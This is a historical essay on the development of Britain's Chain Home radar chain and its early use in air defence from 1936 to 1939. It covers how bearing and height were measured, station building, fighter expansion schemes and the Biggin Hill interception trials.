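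The rate of 25 pulses a second, which had kept out stray echoes from the ionosphere at Orfordness, was also half the frequency of the British mains supply, so every station could time its pulses by the National Grid. An aircraft 200 miles away returned its echo in just over 2 milliseconds, and pulses were 40 milliseconds apart, so headquarters could have neighbouring stations transmit at different moments within the gap. If two stations drifted out of step, one station's pulses ran across the other's screen, and operators called them "running rabbits". When echoes from the ionosphere were bad, some operators quietly shifted their station's timing to push the clutter off the screen. Neale writes that this often caused chaos farther along the chain.

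### Direction from crossed aerials

The operator read an aircraft's distance from the position of its echo on the trace, as at Orfordness. To find its direction, the station compared the signals in two horizontal aerials that crossed at right angles, one running north–south and the other east–west. A horizontal aerial picks up the strongest signal from a wave that arrives broadside and none from one that arrives end-on. An aircraft due east therefore produced a signal only in the north–south aerial, and one due north only in the east–west aerial. An aircraft in between produced a signal in both. At a bearing of 60 degrees, for example, the north–south aerial gave 87 per cent of its maximum signal and the east–west aerial 50 per cent.

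A goniometer converted that proportion into a bearing. It had two fixed coils at right angles, each connected to one of the aerials, and a third coil inside them that the operator turned with a knob. The signal in the third coil rose and fell as it rotated, so the operator turned the knob until the notch in the trace disappeared, then read the bearing from a scale.

The operator looked for the point where the echo vanished because it was much sharper than the point where it was strongest. Turning the coil 10 degrees from the strongest position weakens the signal by only 1.5 per cent, too little to see on a flickering trace, while turning it 10 degrees from the vanishing point brings back 17 per cent of the full signal. When an echo was very weak, she could not tell whether it had vanished or sunk into the noise, so she had to find the maximum instead and correct the reading by 90 degrees.

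The method could not distinguish an aircraft out at sea from one in exactly the opposite direction, over land. To tell which it was, the operator switched in a reflector a quarter of a wavelength behind the receiving aerials and watched whether the echo grew or shrank. She did this "sensing" before reporting a position.

Bearings were the weak point of the system. Distances were good to about a mile, but a bearing could be as much as 12 degrees out, though the error was usually smaller. At 80 miles, the sideways error is

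80 × tan 12° ≈ 17 miles

so a fighter squadron sent to the reported position might never see the raid. Watson-Watt gave a much better figure, about 2 degrees either way at 100 miles, which is an error of 3.5 miles. The two figures are compatible if his describes a well-adjusted station with a clear echo and the larger one describes the worst case. The designers did worry about it. Neale reports that they first expected the goniometer to be too inaccurate, especially under jamming, and considered a scheme by a Corporal Chapman. In his scheme, one station would also receive echoes of its neighbour's pulses and fix the aircraft from distances alone. They dropped it when careful adjustment made the bearings good enough, though the filter rooms later used distances from several stations in much the same way.

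Scanlan describes another drawback of the goniometer. Any setting that made one echo vanish also hid every other aircraft on the same bearing. The first rule for operators was therefore to keep swinging the knob across the whole arc, even when nothing was happening. Two raids at the same distance but in different directions were also a problem, because their echoes fell on the same part of the trace and no single setting removed both.

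### Height from the ground's reflection

To measure height, the designers used the ground in front of the station as a mirror. A wave from a distant aircraft reaches an aerial twice, once directly and once after bouncing off the ground. If the aerial is at height *h* and the aircraft is at an angle *θ* above the horizon, the bounced wave travels farther by 2*h* sin *θ*. The bounce also turns each peak of the wave into a trough.

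For an aircraft close to the horizon, the extra distance is almost zero, and the inverted wave nearly cancels the direct one. As the aircraft rises, the extra distance grows. When it reaches half a wavelength, it makes up for the inversion, and the two waves reinforce each other. That happens when 2*h* sin *θ* = *λ*/2, where *λ* is the wavelength, or

sin θ = λ / 4h

For a wavelength of 12 metres and aerials 65 metres above the ground, sin *θ* is 12 ÷ 260, or 0.046, so *θ* is about 2.6 degrees. The station was most sensitive at that angle, and its sensitivity fell towards zero at the horizon.

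The transmitting aerial had the same pattern, so the signal for a low aircraft was weakened both on the way out and on the way back. At 1 degree, the echo was about a third as strong as at 2.6 degrees, and at half a degree it was less than a tenth as strong. The website Marconi Radar History gives 1 degree as the lower limit of detection. The table below shows how far away an aircraft was when it rose above that limit, allowing for the curve of the earth and assuming a station at sea level.

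| Aircraft's height | Distance at which it reaches 1 degree | Warning at the coast, 200 mph bomber |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 feet | 103 miles | 31 minutes |
| 10,000 feet | 76 miles | 23 minutes |
| 5,000 feet | 43 miles | 13 minutes |
| 1,000 feet | 10 miles | 3 minutes |
| 500 feet | 5 miles | 1.6 minutes |

This was what the RAF had asked for against bombers at their usual heights, but Chain Home gave no more warning of an aircraft at 1,000 feet than a sound mirror did. Stations on high ground gave more warning of low aircraft, because a higher aerial brings the whole radiation pattern closer to the horizon.

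The waves cancelled again at a higher angle, about 5.2 degrees, where the extra distance reached a full wavelength. A bomber approaching at 15,000 feet would enter this gap about 30 miles out and disappear from the screen. The station therefore had a second set of transmitting and receiving aerials at 95 feet, which were most sensitive at 5.9 degrees, and the operator could switch to them.

The lower receiving aerials also let operators measure height. The upper and lower aerials picked up signals of different strengths, and the ratio between them depended on the aircraft's angle of elevation. To find this ratio, the operator connected each set of aerials to its own goniometer coil and turned the knob until the echo vanished, as for a bearing. The formulas above give the following ratios for aerials at 215 and 95 feet, a wavelength of 12 metres and perfectly flat ground.

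| Angle above the horizon | Lower signal ÷ upper signal | Aircraft's height at 50 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.45 | 3,600 feet |
| 1° | 0.46 | 5,900 feet |
| 2° | 0.54 | 10,500 feet |
| 3° | 0.73 | 15,100 feet |
| 4° | 1.28 | 19,700 feet |

The last column uses the formula that Neale gives for the stations' calculators:

height in feet = 5,280 × (R sin θ + R² / 10,000)

Here *R* is the distance in miles, and the second term allows for the curve of the earth. It adds 1,320 feet at 50 miles and 5,280 feet at 100 miles.

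Between half a degree and 1 degree above the horizon, the ratio changes by less than 4 per cent, while the height of an aircraft 50 miles away changes by 2,300 feet. A small error in the reading therefore produced a large error in height, and Marconi Radar History gives 1.5 degrees as the lowest angle at which a station could measure height. A bomber at 10,000 feet reached that angle about 59 miles out, which agrees with Watson-Watt's statement that stations could measure height, to within perhaps 1,500 feet, from about 60 miles. Crews thus knew that a raid was coming, and roughly where, well before they knew its height.

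### Correcting for the site

All this assumed flat ground, ideally for about a mile in front of the aerials, which Britain's coast rarely provided. Uneven ground distorted the height readings and gave permanent echoes that looked like large aircraft. Few sites met every condition in a specification of about 1936, which Neale reprints. It asked for a site well back from the coast with a smooth slope down to the sea. The site had to bear the weight of the steel towers, have a convenient electricity supply and be safe from naval guns. It also had to be inconspicuous from the air, which was hard to achieve with 360-foot towers, and it must not "gravely interfere with grouse shooting".

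So specialists measured each station's errors and corrected for them. An autogyro, a slow aircraft with a free-turning rotor, circled the station and flew straight towards and away from it at fixed heights, while the team compared its true position with the station's readings. According to an account on the website Radar Pages, they often checked the aircraft's position with a theodolite, a surveyor's telescope for measuring angles. The autogyro carried a small radio source that gave a strong, unmistakable signal, so the team did not need the station's transmitter. The station could not keep its normal watch while they worked.

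Each correction was valid for only one direction and one wavelength, which made the original plan for resisting jamming expensive. The designers had intended every station to be able to switch between four wavelengths within 15 seconds, and each wavelength needed its own aerials, goniometer and corrections. They later settled for two wavelengths. According to Brown, this left most east-coast-type stations with one steel tower and two timber towers they did not need.

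The corrections went into an electrical calculator, built with rotating switches like those in telephone exchanges. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, the operator entered the distance by moving a cursor along the trace to the echo. Once the goniometer was in position, she pressed a button to enter its reading. The calculator selected the correction for that direction, worked out the height and converted distance and bearing into a map reference. It displayed the result in illuminated figures, which another member of the crew read out over the telephone. Operators called it the "fruit machine", the British name for a slot machine.

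### What the operator could see

An approaching aircraft first appeared as a tiny break in the flickering noise along the trace. In Scanlan's account, the operator then sensed the echo to make sure that it was in front of the station, and announced a new echo and its distance. She sensed again to find which side of the line of shoot it was on, took a bearing and finally tried to measure its height. Meanwhile she had to keep updating her readings on the aircraft she was already following and look out for new ones. The whole crew shared a telephone line with a plotter in the filter room, who could ask for another bearing or a height, or mention that the next station had seen something 120 miles away.

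A station's performance depended heavily on the skill of the person at the screen. Neale writes that experienced operators, especially members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force, followed aircraft whose echoes were well below the noise level. He says nobody fully understood how they did it, and compares it to picking out one voice at a noisy party. The steady repetition of the trace must have helped.

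The size of a raid was the hardest thing to judge. Operators could identify groups of two or three aircraft fairly easily, because their echoes beat together in recognisable ways, as the Orfordness team had found in July 1935. They could also press a button that shortened the pulse from 20 microseconds to 6. The shorter pulse could separate aircraft whose distances from the station differed by about 900 metres, compared with 3 kilometres for the longer one. Many operators also set the receiver to admit a wider band of frequencies than theory recommended. This let in more noise but preserved the fine detail of the echo, which Neale says helped them to recognise patterns and estimate numbers.

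Observers relied on experience to count large formations. Watson-Watt claimed that they eventually learned to count up to 100 or 150 aircraft to within about 10 per cent. That seems generous, because when many echoes overlap at random, the average height of the combined notch grows only with the square root of the number of aircraft. A formation of 150 gives a notch just 22 per cent taller than one of 100, and both notches constantly rise and fall. A formation's echo also changed when it spread out or turned, even if the number of aircraft stayed the same. The RAF Museum notes that crews sometimes misread both the height and the strength of a raid, and that these errors put fighter pilots in danger. Watson-Watt's figure probably describes what the best observers could do late in the war with a clear trace.

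Operators could not tell from the trace what type of aircraft was approaching, or whether it was an RAF bomber coming home or a German one coming to attack. To identify its own aircraft, the RAF fitted them with a small set that received the radar pulse and sent back a stronger, coded reply.

### The third best

Watson-Watt later summed up his approach as the "Cult of the Imperfect". The International Churchill Society quotes the slogan from his 1959 memoir: "Give them the third best to go on with". The second best, he wrote, comes too late, and the best never comes. He also wrote that the cult had been unconscious at the time, so the slogan may make his choices look more deliberate than they were. Scanlan writes that most of the parts of Chain Home were in routine use before 1930 and that, with so little time, the less the team had to develop, the better.

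The team chose a wavelength of 12 metres partly because high-power transmitters for it already existed and partly because Wilkins mistakenly thought a bomber's wings had to match it. A radio beam 12 to 15 degrees wide needs an aerial about four wavelengths across, and at 12 metres that meant a structure some 50 metres wide, too large to turn to follow an aircraft. The long wavelength also required enormous towers that any enemy could see, and it made the station most sensitive at angles too far above the horizon. Watson-Watt wrote that in almost any other circumstances the scheme would have been turned down for its low engineering efficiency.

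The introduction that Radar Pages adds to Neale's article quotes an American officer, Major Gregory Clark, who in 1997 called Chain Home "a dead end technology with serious shortcomings". He was right that it was a dead end, since later radars used much shorter wavelengths and moving beams. The introduction replies that if Britain had waited for better technology, it would have had no working system when war came. That is convincing for the best alternative, radar on wavelengths of about 10 centimetres, which British engineers first flew only in early 1941. It is less convincing for the second best, radar on 1.5 metres, which reached the coast within a few months of the outbreak of war, well before the Battle of Britain. But this radar was added to a working chain with trained crews, and it is hard to see how the RAF could have had either by then if it had waited.

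That addition was Chain Home Low. An Army team at Bawdsey, the radar research station in Suffolk, had been developing a radar to find ships for the coastal guns. In 1939 trials it also detected a seaplane 20 miles away, flying at only 500 feet. Watson-Watt ordered 24 sets for the RAF that July. They worked so well because their most sensitive angle was much lower than Chain Home's. With a wavelength of 1.5 metres and an aerial on a 200-foot tower, the formula gives an angle of about a third of a degree, compared with 2.6 degrees for Chain Home.

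The shorter wavelength also made the aerial small enough to turn. According to Brown, crews at the first stations turned it by hand, using an upturned bicycle frame bolted to the floor. Wooden handles replaced the pedals, and a chain ran up through the roof to the aerial. The transmitting and receiving aerials stood 100 to 200 feet apart, each above its own hut, and had to point the same way.

The RAF Museum gives Chain Home Low a range of up to 110 miles against aircraft at 500 feet, but that cannot be its normal range. The curve of the earth hides an aircraft at that height from a 200-foot tower beyond about 50 miles, so the figure probably applies to higher aircraft or unusual weather. Even 50 miles was ten times Chain Home's range at that height. The new sets could not measure height and detected aircraft only in the direction the aerial was pointing, so the RAF used them alongside the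 older stations. They also could not follow raids over land, because the ground returned strong echoes. Once bombers had crossed the coast, the RAF still depended on the Observer Corps to track them by sight and sound.

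## Building the chain, 1936–1939

In December 1935 the government ordered five stations, to be built between Bawdsey in Suffolk and South Foreland near Dover by August 1936. They first worked together in an air exercise in August 1938. Between those two dates, the Air Ministry decided to build fifteen more, when only one of the first five worked properly.

### Why the first stations were late

Watson-Watt's team had outgrown Orfordness by the end of 1935. Wilkins remembered high ground near Bawdsey Manor, about ten miles away, and within weeks the Air Ministry had bought the estate. It paid £24,000 according to Bawdsey Radar's *A world first* (2017), or £23,000 according to Bournemouth University's *Work at Bawdsey Manor*. The scientists moved in during February and March 1936 and turned the stables and outbuildings into workshops. Bawdsey became the laboratory, the chain's headquarters and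 its first station, so the people still inventing radar also had to get it built.

The design was not yet settled. In October 1935 Watson-Watt meant to put a pair of receiving sites about ten miles from each transmitter, because the outgoing pulse swamped any closer receiver, according to Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system*. The stations as built had the transmitter and receiver on one site, a few hundred yards apart. The team had also changed the working wavelength twice during 1935, and it did not add height measurement until early 1937. The towers went up slowly, and *Disarmament and Rearmament*, the second chapter of the official history of home defence, mentions "other setbacks" without listing them.

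More staff would have helped, but the country had few trained radio researchers, and the need for secrecy made it harder to recruit them. The Army and Navy soon wanted radar as well. In February 1936 Dr E. T. Paris of the War Office visited Bawdsey, and later joined Watson-Watt there with a small staff of his own. The Admiralty appointed a scientist to keep its signal school in touch with the experiments. By the autumn of 1937 Bowen had a crude set working in an Anson aircraft on a wavelength of about a metre. According to Purbeck Radar, it detected other aircraft, as well as warships several miles away in appalling weather.

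The scientists had to choose between these projects, and until 1938 they largely made the choice themselves, because hardly anyone else knew enough to make it. They put the coastal stations first. The official historian thinks they were right, but as a result several of the devices needed against night bombers came too late to achieve much when Britain most needed them.

The RAF had planned a large programme of exercises for the autumn of 1936 to try out the new stations, but the stations were not ready, so it postponed the exercises and held a smaller trial at Bawdsey in September. The results were poor. The RAF needed the distance, bearing, height and rough size of each raid, accurately and all at once, and Bawdsey's crew could not yet supply them. Tizard, who had backed the project from its first week, warned Watson-Watt that unless the results improved soon he would have to advise the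 Air Ministry against building more stations.

### Twenty stations instead of five

The next exercise went better. *Radar Personalities* describes a 1937 trial that used three of the original five stations and was successful enough to secure the chain's future. But according to the official history, only one of the stations was in satisfactory working order that summer.

The Air Ministry concluded that the cautious course, completing the other four stations and learning from them before ordering the rest, would certainly not deliver the full chain before the spring of 1940. This was hard to accept given the news from Germany. In the autumn of 1936 the Air Staff had put German strength at about 1,100 front-line aircraft, against 696 in the RAF's home force, and had warned the government to expect at least 4,000 eventually. So the ministry proposed to start on all the remaining stations at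 once and to speed up the first five so that at least those would be ready by 1938. The Treasury agreed in August 1937.

Watson-Watt's earlier plan covered the coast from the Tyne to Southampton. The new one stretched from north of St Andrews, in Scotland, to St Catherine's Point on the Isle of Wight. *Radar Personalities* says the ministry ordered "twenty more stations", which would make twenty-five, but the official history gives fifteen more, making twenty, which fits what the RAF later built. The figures are easy to confuse because the ministry ordered twenty sets of equipment in November 1937, probably to equip the whole chain, including the first five stations, to one standard.

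In 1937 the Air Ministry expected the finished stations to detect all aircraft above 3,000 feet between Lowestoft and St Catherine's Point at ranges of up to 40 miles. It would accept less north of Lowestoft, except near a few ports. Forty miles was half the best range achieved at Orfordness. That range gave a squadron of Hawker Furies time to meet a raid in front of London, but not quite enough to meet one at the coast. The ministry was therefore willing to pay for the whole chain on the basis of barely adequate performance, relying on later improvements to the equipment. Those improvements came, and much longer ranges became common.

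Other plans already depended on the stations. In 1935 a committee under Brooke-Popham had redesigned the defences to face Germany, with a belt of anti-aircraft guns in front of the fighters. In 1936 the RAF abolished the belt and sent the guns elsewhere, because it expected radar to let the fighters meet raids at the coast or out at sea. No station could yet guide them there. Churchill wrote later, in a passage reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Radar Stations*, that by autumn 1937 the air defence plans assumed that scientists would keep their promises for "the still unproven Radar".

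### Contracts, lines and crews

Metropolitan-Vickers made the transmitters, A. C. Cossor the receivers and the Radio Transmission Equipment Company the goniometers. Warfare History Network, a popular military history site, gives the cost of the twenty sets as £380,000, or £19,000 each, and reports that fifteen were in place by the end of 1938. Splitting the work among three firms brought in factories that already had the right skills and left Bawdsey's scientists to make the parts work together.

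To save time, the RAF began using stations before their permanent towers were ready. Brown describes stations passing through an advance, an intermediate and a final stage. Crews could start watching with temporary equipment while builders finished the site, but this equipment had a shorter range and gave less reliable readings. Published counts of "working" stations in 1938 and 1939 are hard to compare because a working station may have been either temporary or finished.

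The Air Ministry could not hide a row of 360-foot towers on a headland, so it disguised their purpose by calling the sites Radio Direction Finding stations. Direction finding was already a familiar way of locating a ship or aircraft from its own transmissions. Watson-Watt dates the first public disclosure of radar to 1941. The secrecy hurt Lord Swinton politically. He was the Air Secretary who had secured the chain's funding, but when he resigned in 1938, under attack over the slow growth of the RAF, he could not mention the chain in his own defence.

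A radar report was useful only if it reached Fighter Command within a minute or so, which required telephone lines from every station. Much of the RAF's traffic between its home stations still went by wireless, and by 1937 its signals staff had concluded that this would be inadequate in war and that they needed many landlines. The Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, had to provide them. The lines were still incomplete in September 1938 and the following spring. In the summer of 1939 the Postmaster-General made the essential ones available to the air defences.

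At the end of 1936 the Air Ministry put Squadron Leader R. G. Hart, a signals officer from the fighter group that covered south-east England, in charge of radar training. The RAF took over the Bawdsey station from the scientists in September 1937. This mattered because crews on night shifts needed sets they could work without a physicist's help, and their difficulties showed the scientists what to fix. Later many of the operators were women. Watson-Watt always claimed that using women was his idea, and he repeated the claim before a royal commission on awards to inventors in 1951.

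By 1938 the project was too large for Bawdsey to run. The Air Ministry set up a radar directorate under Watson-Watt, and Rowe, who had been the Tizard Committee's secretary, took over at Bawdsey. A committee of the three services began to decide which kinds of radar had priority.

### Fighters to use the warning

Warning of a raid would have achieved little with the fighters of 1936, which were all biplanes. Sidney Camm at Hawker and R. J. Mitchell at Supermarine designed the fast monoplanes that replaced them, the Hurricane and the Spitfire, while the Air Ministry was still writing its requirements. In the spring of 1935 Squadron Leader R. S. Sorley saw full-size models of both and urged his superiors to prepare for production before the prototypes had flown. They refused, but he did persuade them to fit eight guns instead of four.

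The Air Ministry ordered 600 Hurricanes and 310 Spitfires in June 1936. The first Hurricanes reached a squadron in December 1937 and the first Spitfires in August 1938, the month the first five radar stations worked together. The aircraft and the stations started within months of each other, and each took about three years to go from idea to service.

The number of fighters to buy was debated separately, and for most of these years the advocates of bombers prevailed. The government announced a series of expansion "schemes", each identified by a letter. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, the opening chapter of the official history of the RAF in the war, describes the aircraft in the first, Scheme A of July 1934, as mostly "for the shop-window". The scheme was meant to impress Germany and allowed only £1.2 million for reserves over five years. The table gives the home force under the main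 schemes, with figures for J and K from the website Air of Authority.

| Scheme | Date | Bomber squadrons | Fighter squadrons | Bomber squadrons per fighter squadron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | July 1934 | 43 | 28 | 1.5 |
| C | 1935 | 70 | 35 | 2.0 |
| F | February 1936 | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| J | Autumn 1937 | 90 | 38 | 2.4 |
| K | Early 1938 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| L | Spring 1938 | 73 | 38 | 1.9 |
| M | November 1938 | 85 | 50 | 1.7 |

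The fighters' share fell for three years while the evidence for radar was improving. Most of the Air Staff still believed that only attack could give lasting safety, and saw the defences as a way of surviving the first weeks. A committee under Dowding, asked by the government to design an ideal defence without worrying about supply, reported in February 1937 that Britain needed forty-five fighter squadrons. The Committee of Imperial Defence approved this in principle that summer, at about the time the Treasury approved the full radar chain, but the schemes did not reach that number until the end of 1938.

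The turning point came in December 1937, when Sir Thomas Inskip rejected the premise of Scheme J, the Air Staff's proposal that autumn to match Germany in bombers. Inskip, a lawyer whom Baldwin had made Minister for Co-ordination of Defence in 1936, had to fit the demands of all three services into what the Treasury thought the country could afford. He argued that Germany would want to win quickly, before Britain could draw on its larger resources, so the RAF's first task was to stop a knock-out blow. It did not need as many bombers as Germany to do that, and fighters were much cheaper. The Air Staff objected, but the Cabinet sided with Inskip on 22 December.

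Scheme K, drawn up in response to Inskip, cut thirteen bomber squadrons and added no fighters. Ten of its thirty-eight fighter squadrons were for an army in France, which left twenty-eight at home, no more than Scheme A had promised. These figures weaken the story, common in popular accounts, that a civilian saved Fighter Command from the bomber enthusiasts at this point. Inskip did change the test that a scheme had to pass. After December 1937 the Air Ministry could no longer justify its force by pointing to the size of Germany's, and when ministers were next alarmed and had money to spend, they spent more of it on defence.

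Germany's seizure of Austria in March 1938 alarmed the British government, which dropped its rule that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade and let the Air Ministry order up to 12,000 aircraft for delivery by the spring of 1940. Scheme L kept thirty-eight fighter squadrons but made them larger, for a total of 608 front-line aircraft, compared with 420 under Scheme F. With factories on double shifts, manufacturers expected to produce 4,000 aircraft of all types by April 1939 and 8,000 in the following year.

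### What the chain cost

The radar chain cost far less than this programme. Scheme F alone set aside £50 million for reserves of aircraft and equipment. The twenty radar sets cost £380,000, less than 1 per cent of that and about a third of the small sum that Scheme A had allowed for reserves. That excluded the land, towers, buildings, generators, telephone lines and crews that the RAF also needed. Bournemouth University reports that in December 1935 the Treasury earmarked £1 million for continuing the radar work and approved £60,000 for the first five stations. If the chain cost about £1 million up to the war, which is uncertain, that was 2 per cent of the sum for Scheme F's reserves.

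The Treasury paid for a year of experiments in 1935, then for five stations, and for the other fifteen only after a further twenty months and a successful exercise. Neale writes in his 1985 article on Radar Pages that the programme had the highest priority and "virtually unlimited finance". The second claim exaggerates how readily the money came, but no source records the Treasury refusing a request for the chain, and the delays had other causes. The official historian doubts that Britain could have found enough trained researchers to pursue every kind of radar at once, even with unlimited money.

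A shortage of money delayed Britain's anti-aircraft guns. In 1935 the government approved only part of the first stage of the new gun and searchlight plan, for completion in 1940, because it had decided to spend little on the Army, which supplied the gunners. By the summer of 1936 Britain had about sixty usable anti-aircraft guns and 120 searchlights. New guns took years to design and manufacture, so the money that ministers found in 1938 could not make up for the delay.

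### Munich

The five stations first worked together a month before the crisis over Czechoslovakia in September 1938. During the crisis they began a continuous watch, and Churchill records that they tracked Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain's aeroplane to and from his meetings with Hitler. The chain covered only the coast from the Wash to Dungeness, so on 16 September Air Vice-Marshal Richard Peirse of the Air Staff ordered emergency stations at West Beckham in Norfolk, Ravenscar in Yorkshire and Drone Hill, near St Abb's Head in Scotland. Brown's *Radar in Scotland* explains that they used mobile equipment meant for service overseas, and that Drone Hill was on the air twelve days after the order. A permanent station took a year or more, most of it spent on towers and buildings.

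The fighters were further behind than the radar. Fighter Command could mobilise twenty-nine squadrons. Five had Hurricanes, whose guns did not yet work above 15,000 feet. Five had Gladiators, late biplanes that could catch bombers but not modern fighters, and the other nineteen had older types. There was no stored reserve of fighters, according to *The Eve of the War*, a later chapter of the official history of home defence.

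That autumn the new Air Secretary, Sir Kingsley Wood, announced, on Inskip's advice, that fighters would have priority. Scheme M of November 1938 raised the target to fifty fighter squadrons by 1942, though it still planned for more bombers than fighters and replaced the lighter bombers with heavy ones, which were much more expensive. Over the next year, factory output mattered more than the scheme. Deliveries of Hurricanes and Spitfires rose sharply and for a time ran about a quarter above forecast, but equipping every squadron with them would have left none in reserve, so the Air Ministry converted Blenheim bombers into fighters as a stopgap.

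### The chain on 3 September 1939

Churchill writes that eighteen stations, from Dundee to Portsmouth, began a twenty-four-hour watch in the spring of 1939. According to the official history, only about two-thirds of the planned stations, or roughly thirteen, were ready then. Both can be right if Churchill counted stations still running on temporary equipment. During the summer, skeleton crews kept watch in Fighter Command's operations rooms. German aircraft began flying over the North Sea and the Channel in June, without entering British territory. The RAF used these months to modify the radar equipment and to order Chain Home Low.

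Accounts differ by a station or two on how many Chain Home stations were working when war began. *The Eve of the War* puts all twenty in operation, Air of Authority counts nineteen by August, and Military Wiki's *Radar Coverage 1939-1940* lists twenty-one. Twenty is the best figure, because it comes from the official historian, who had the government's records, and matches the number approved in 1937. Temporary stations probably explain the difference. In spring 1939, for example, the RAF moved the set at Ravenscar to Orkney to protect the fleet's base at Scapa Flow until a permanent station was ready, and a historian can reasonably count it or leave it out.

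Whatever the exact number, the chain was much closer to complete than the rest of the air defences. The table compares what the government had approved for the main scheme of home defence with what was in place when war broke out.

| | Approved | In place, September 1939 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home stations | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Fighter squadrons | 46 | 35 | 76% |
| Searchlights | 4,128 | 2,700 | 65% |
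| Balloons | 1,450 | 624 | 43% |
| Heavy anti-aircraft guns | 2,232 | 695 | 31% |
| Light anti-aircraft guns (barrels) | 1,860 | 253 | 14% |

The comparison makes the chain look slightly better than it was, because its target dated from 1937, while the government had raised the others as late as 1939. The stations' equipment was also still imperfect. But the chain was the newest part of the defences, and five years earlier nobody had known how to build it.

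Fighter Command mobilised thirty-nine squadrons, four of which were to go to France with the Army. Sixteen had Hurricanes and ten had Spitfires, so twenty-six had modern fighters, compared with five at the time of Munich. Seven had converted Blenheims, four had Gladiators and two had obsolescent types. There were about 300 aircraft in reserve.

The gap in low-level coverage mattered most to the radar crews. No Chain Home Low station was ready on 3 September, and the first opened on 1 November, according to Air of Authority's *Ground Radar Stations in the UK, 1937*. Until then the RAF had almost no radar warning of bombers crossing the sea at 500 feet.

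## Turning radar plots into interceptions, 1936–1939

The radar chain could warn the RAF that bombers were coming but could not bring a fighter within sight of them. By the time a squadron had taken off and climbed, a raid might be fifty miles from where an operator had first detected it, and she had measured its height only roughly. Pilots could see for a few miles on a clear day and much less in cloud. Somebody on the ground had to work out where the bombers would be and steer the squadron there by radio. The RAF learned to do this in trials that began in August 1936.

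### The Biggin Hill trials

Tizard had been a pilot in the First World War. According to Bournemouth University and Purbeck Radar's *Sir Henry Tizard*, that experience made him realise that a pilot would need guidance to the right place even if radar found the enemy. Watson-Watt had given another reason in February 1936, when he predicted that success by day would drive the enemy to attack at night or through cloud, where a pilot would need much closer guidance.

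On 13 July 1936 Tizard asked the Deputy Chief of the Air Staff, Air Marshal Christopher Courtney, for a series of trials. According to Katharine Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*, he wanted to know how long a fighter would take to intercept a bomber if controllers knew roughly where the bomber was when it was ten minutes from the coast. The planners assumed that radar would give fifteen minutes' warning, in which time a 200 mph bomber covers 50 miles. The extra five minutes may allow for working out the raid's position and passing it on. Watson-Watt's team also wanted to know how close ground controllers could bring a fighter, because airborne interception radar would have to take over from there.

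The trials began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. Its commander, Wing Commander Eustace Grenfell, ran them with a navigation specialist, Squadron Leader Robert Ragg, and a scientist, Dr B. G. Dickins. They had no radar until well into 1937, so the staff imitated radar reports. The first bombers flew straight from a known starting point at an agreed height. Later ones changed course when they liked, then height, and finally speed as well.

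| Period | What the bombers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1936 | Flew a straight, agreed course at an agreed height | Fighters intercepted on 26 of 28 runs (93%) |
| Autumn 1936 | Changed course at will | Controllers had to redirect the fighters often, and some runs failed |
| End of 1936 | Kept to a known height | Interceptions on more than 90% of runs |
| End of 1936 | Changed height, or flew above the arriving fighters | Interceptions on about 60% of runs |
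| Up to April 1937 | Changed height, speed and course | Fighters came within three miles in 85% of 20 trials |

The last result is the most impressive because those bombers behaved most like real ones, but its test was easier. A pilot three miles away would often see a formation by day, but he had not yet intercepted it. There were also only twenty trials, so each one changes the success rate by five percentage points. The imitation reports were probably better than any Chain Home station could have supplied in 1937, so the trials showed only that the steering worked when the information was good.

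Height mattered because a fighter that arrived below the bombers had to climb while they flew on. Controllers learned to send fighters up early and, if they could, place them above the raid.

At first the staff calculated each course with trigonometry and mechanical calculators, but the bomber kept moving while they worked. The two navigation officers asked for a machine that would produce a course automatically from the wind, speeds and positions. Then Grenfell lost patience with the "confounded machines" and directed a perfect interception by eye. The RAF officers concluded that a practised eye was best, at least for the time being.

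### The equal-angle rule

Tizard found a simple rule for judging an interception course by eye. The controller imagined a line on the map from the fighter to the bomber and judged the angle between that line and the bomber's track. He then steered the fighter at the same angle to the line, on the same side. The line and the two tracks form an isosceles triangle, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach its tip together. Controllers called this the "Tizzy angle".

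If the aircraft start *d* miles apart and the angle is *θ*, each flies

d / (2 cos θ)

Suppose a bomber is 40 miles due east of a fighter and flying north-west on a course of 310 degrees, and both aircraft fly at 200 mph. The line from the bomber to the fighter runs due west, at 270 degrees, so the bomber's course is 40 degrees off that line. The fighter's line to the bomber runs due east, at 90 degrees, and the controller subtracts the same 40 degrees and orders a course of 50. Each aircraft then flies 20 ÷ cos 40°, or 26 miles, and they meet after 7.8 minutes, 20 miles east and 17 miles north of where the fighter started.

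The controller could check the course without further calculation. Both aircraft move north at the same rate, so the bomber stays due east of the fighter while the distance between them shrinks. After three minutes each has flown 10 miles, and they are 25 miles apart. If the next plot shows that the bomber is no longer due east, it has changed course or the wind has made the calculation wrong, and the controller draws a new line and judges a new angle.

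The next table shows how much longer an interception takes as the angle grows, for aircraft that start 40 miles apart and fly at 200 mph.

| Angle | Each aircraft flies | Time to meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (head-on) | 20 miles | 6 minutes |
| 20° | 21 miles | 6.4 minutes |
| 40° | 26 miles | 7.8 minutes |
| 60° | 40 miles | 12 minutes |
| 75° | 77 miles | 23 minutes |

At 90 degrees the tracks are parallel and the aircraft never meet. A controller therefore wanted his squadron well ahead of a raid and close to its path, so he had to order it to take off early.

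The rule also worked for a faster fighter, though it wasted a little time. In the example, a 250 mph fighter reaches the meeting point after 6.3 minutes and has to circle for a minute and a half. An exact calculation would send it on a course of 59 degrees to meet the bomber after 6.5 minutes, about four miles earlier on the bomber's path. But that calculation requires both speeds, and the controller often knew neither very well. The equal-angle rule needed only the aircraft's positions and the bomber's direction, which he could see on the map.

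It could not correct for errors in the fighter's own position, which controllers estimated by dead reckoning from its speed, course and time in the air. On a 26-mile flight, a steering error of 5 degrees puts the pilot 2.3 miles off. A 20 mph wind that nobody had allowed for carries him another 2.6 miles in the 7.8 minutes the flight takes. Together these errors could put him more than three miles off, too far to have a fair chance of seeing the enemy. In a note of 3 September 1936, Tizard wrote that the error grew with the length of the chase and with every turn the bombers made. He concluded that controllers would have to measure where their own fighters were, and that the obvious way was to take bearings on the fighters' radios.

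The system had an advantage that Tizard had not aimed for. In a report Campbell quotes, the sector commander said it gave pilots great confidence, because somebody on the ground always knew roughly where they were and could bring them home in bad weather.

### Why the plots needed filtering

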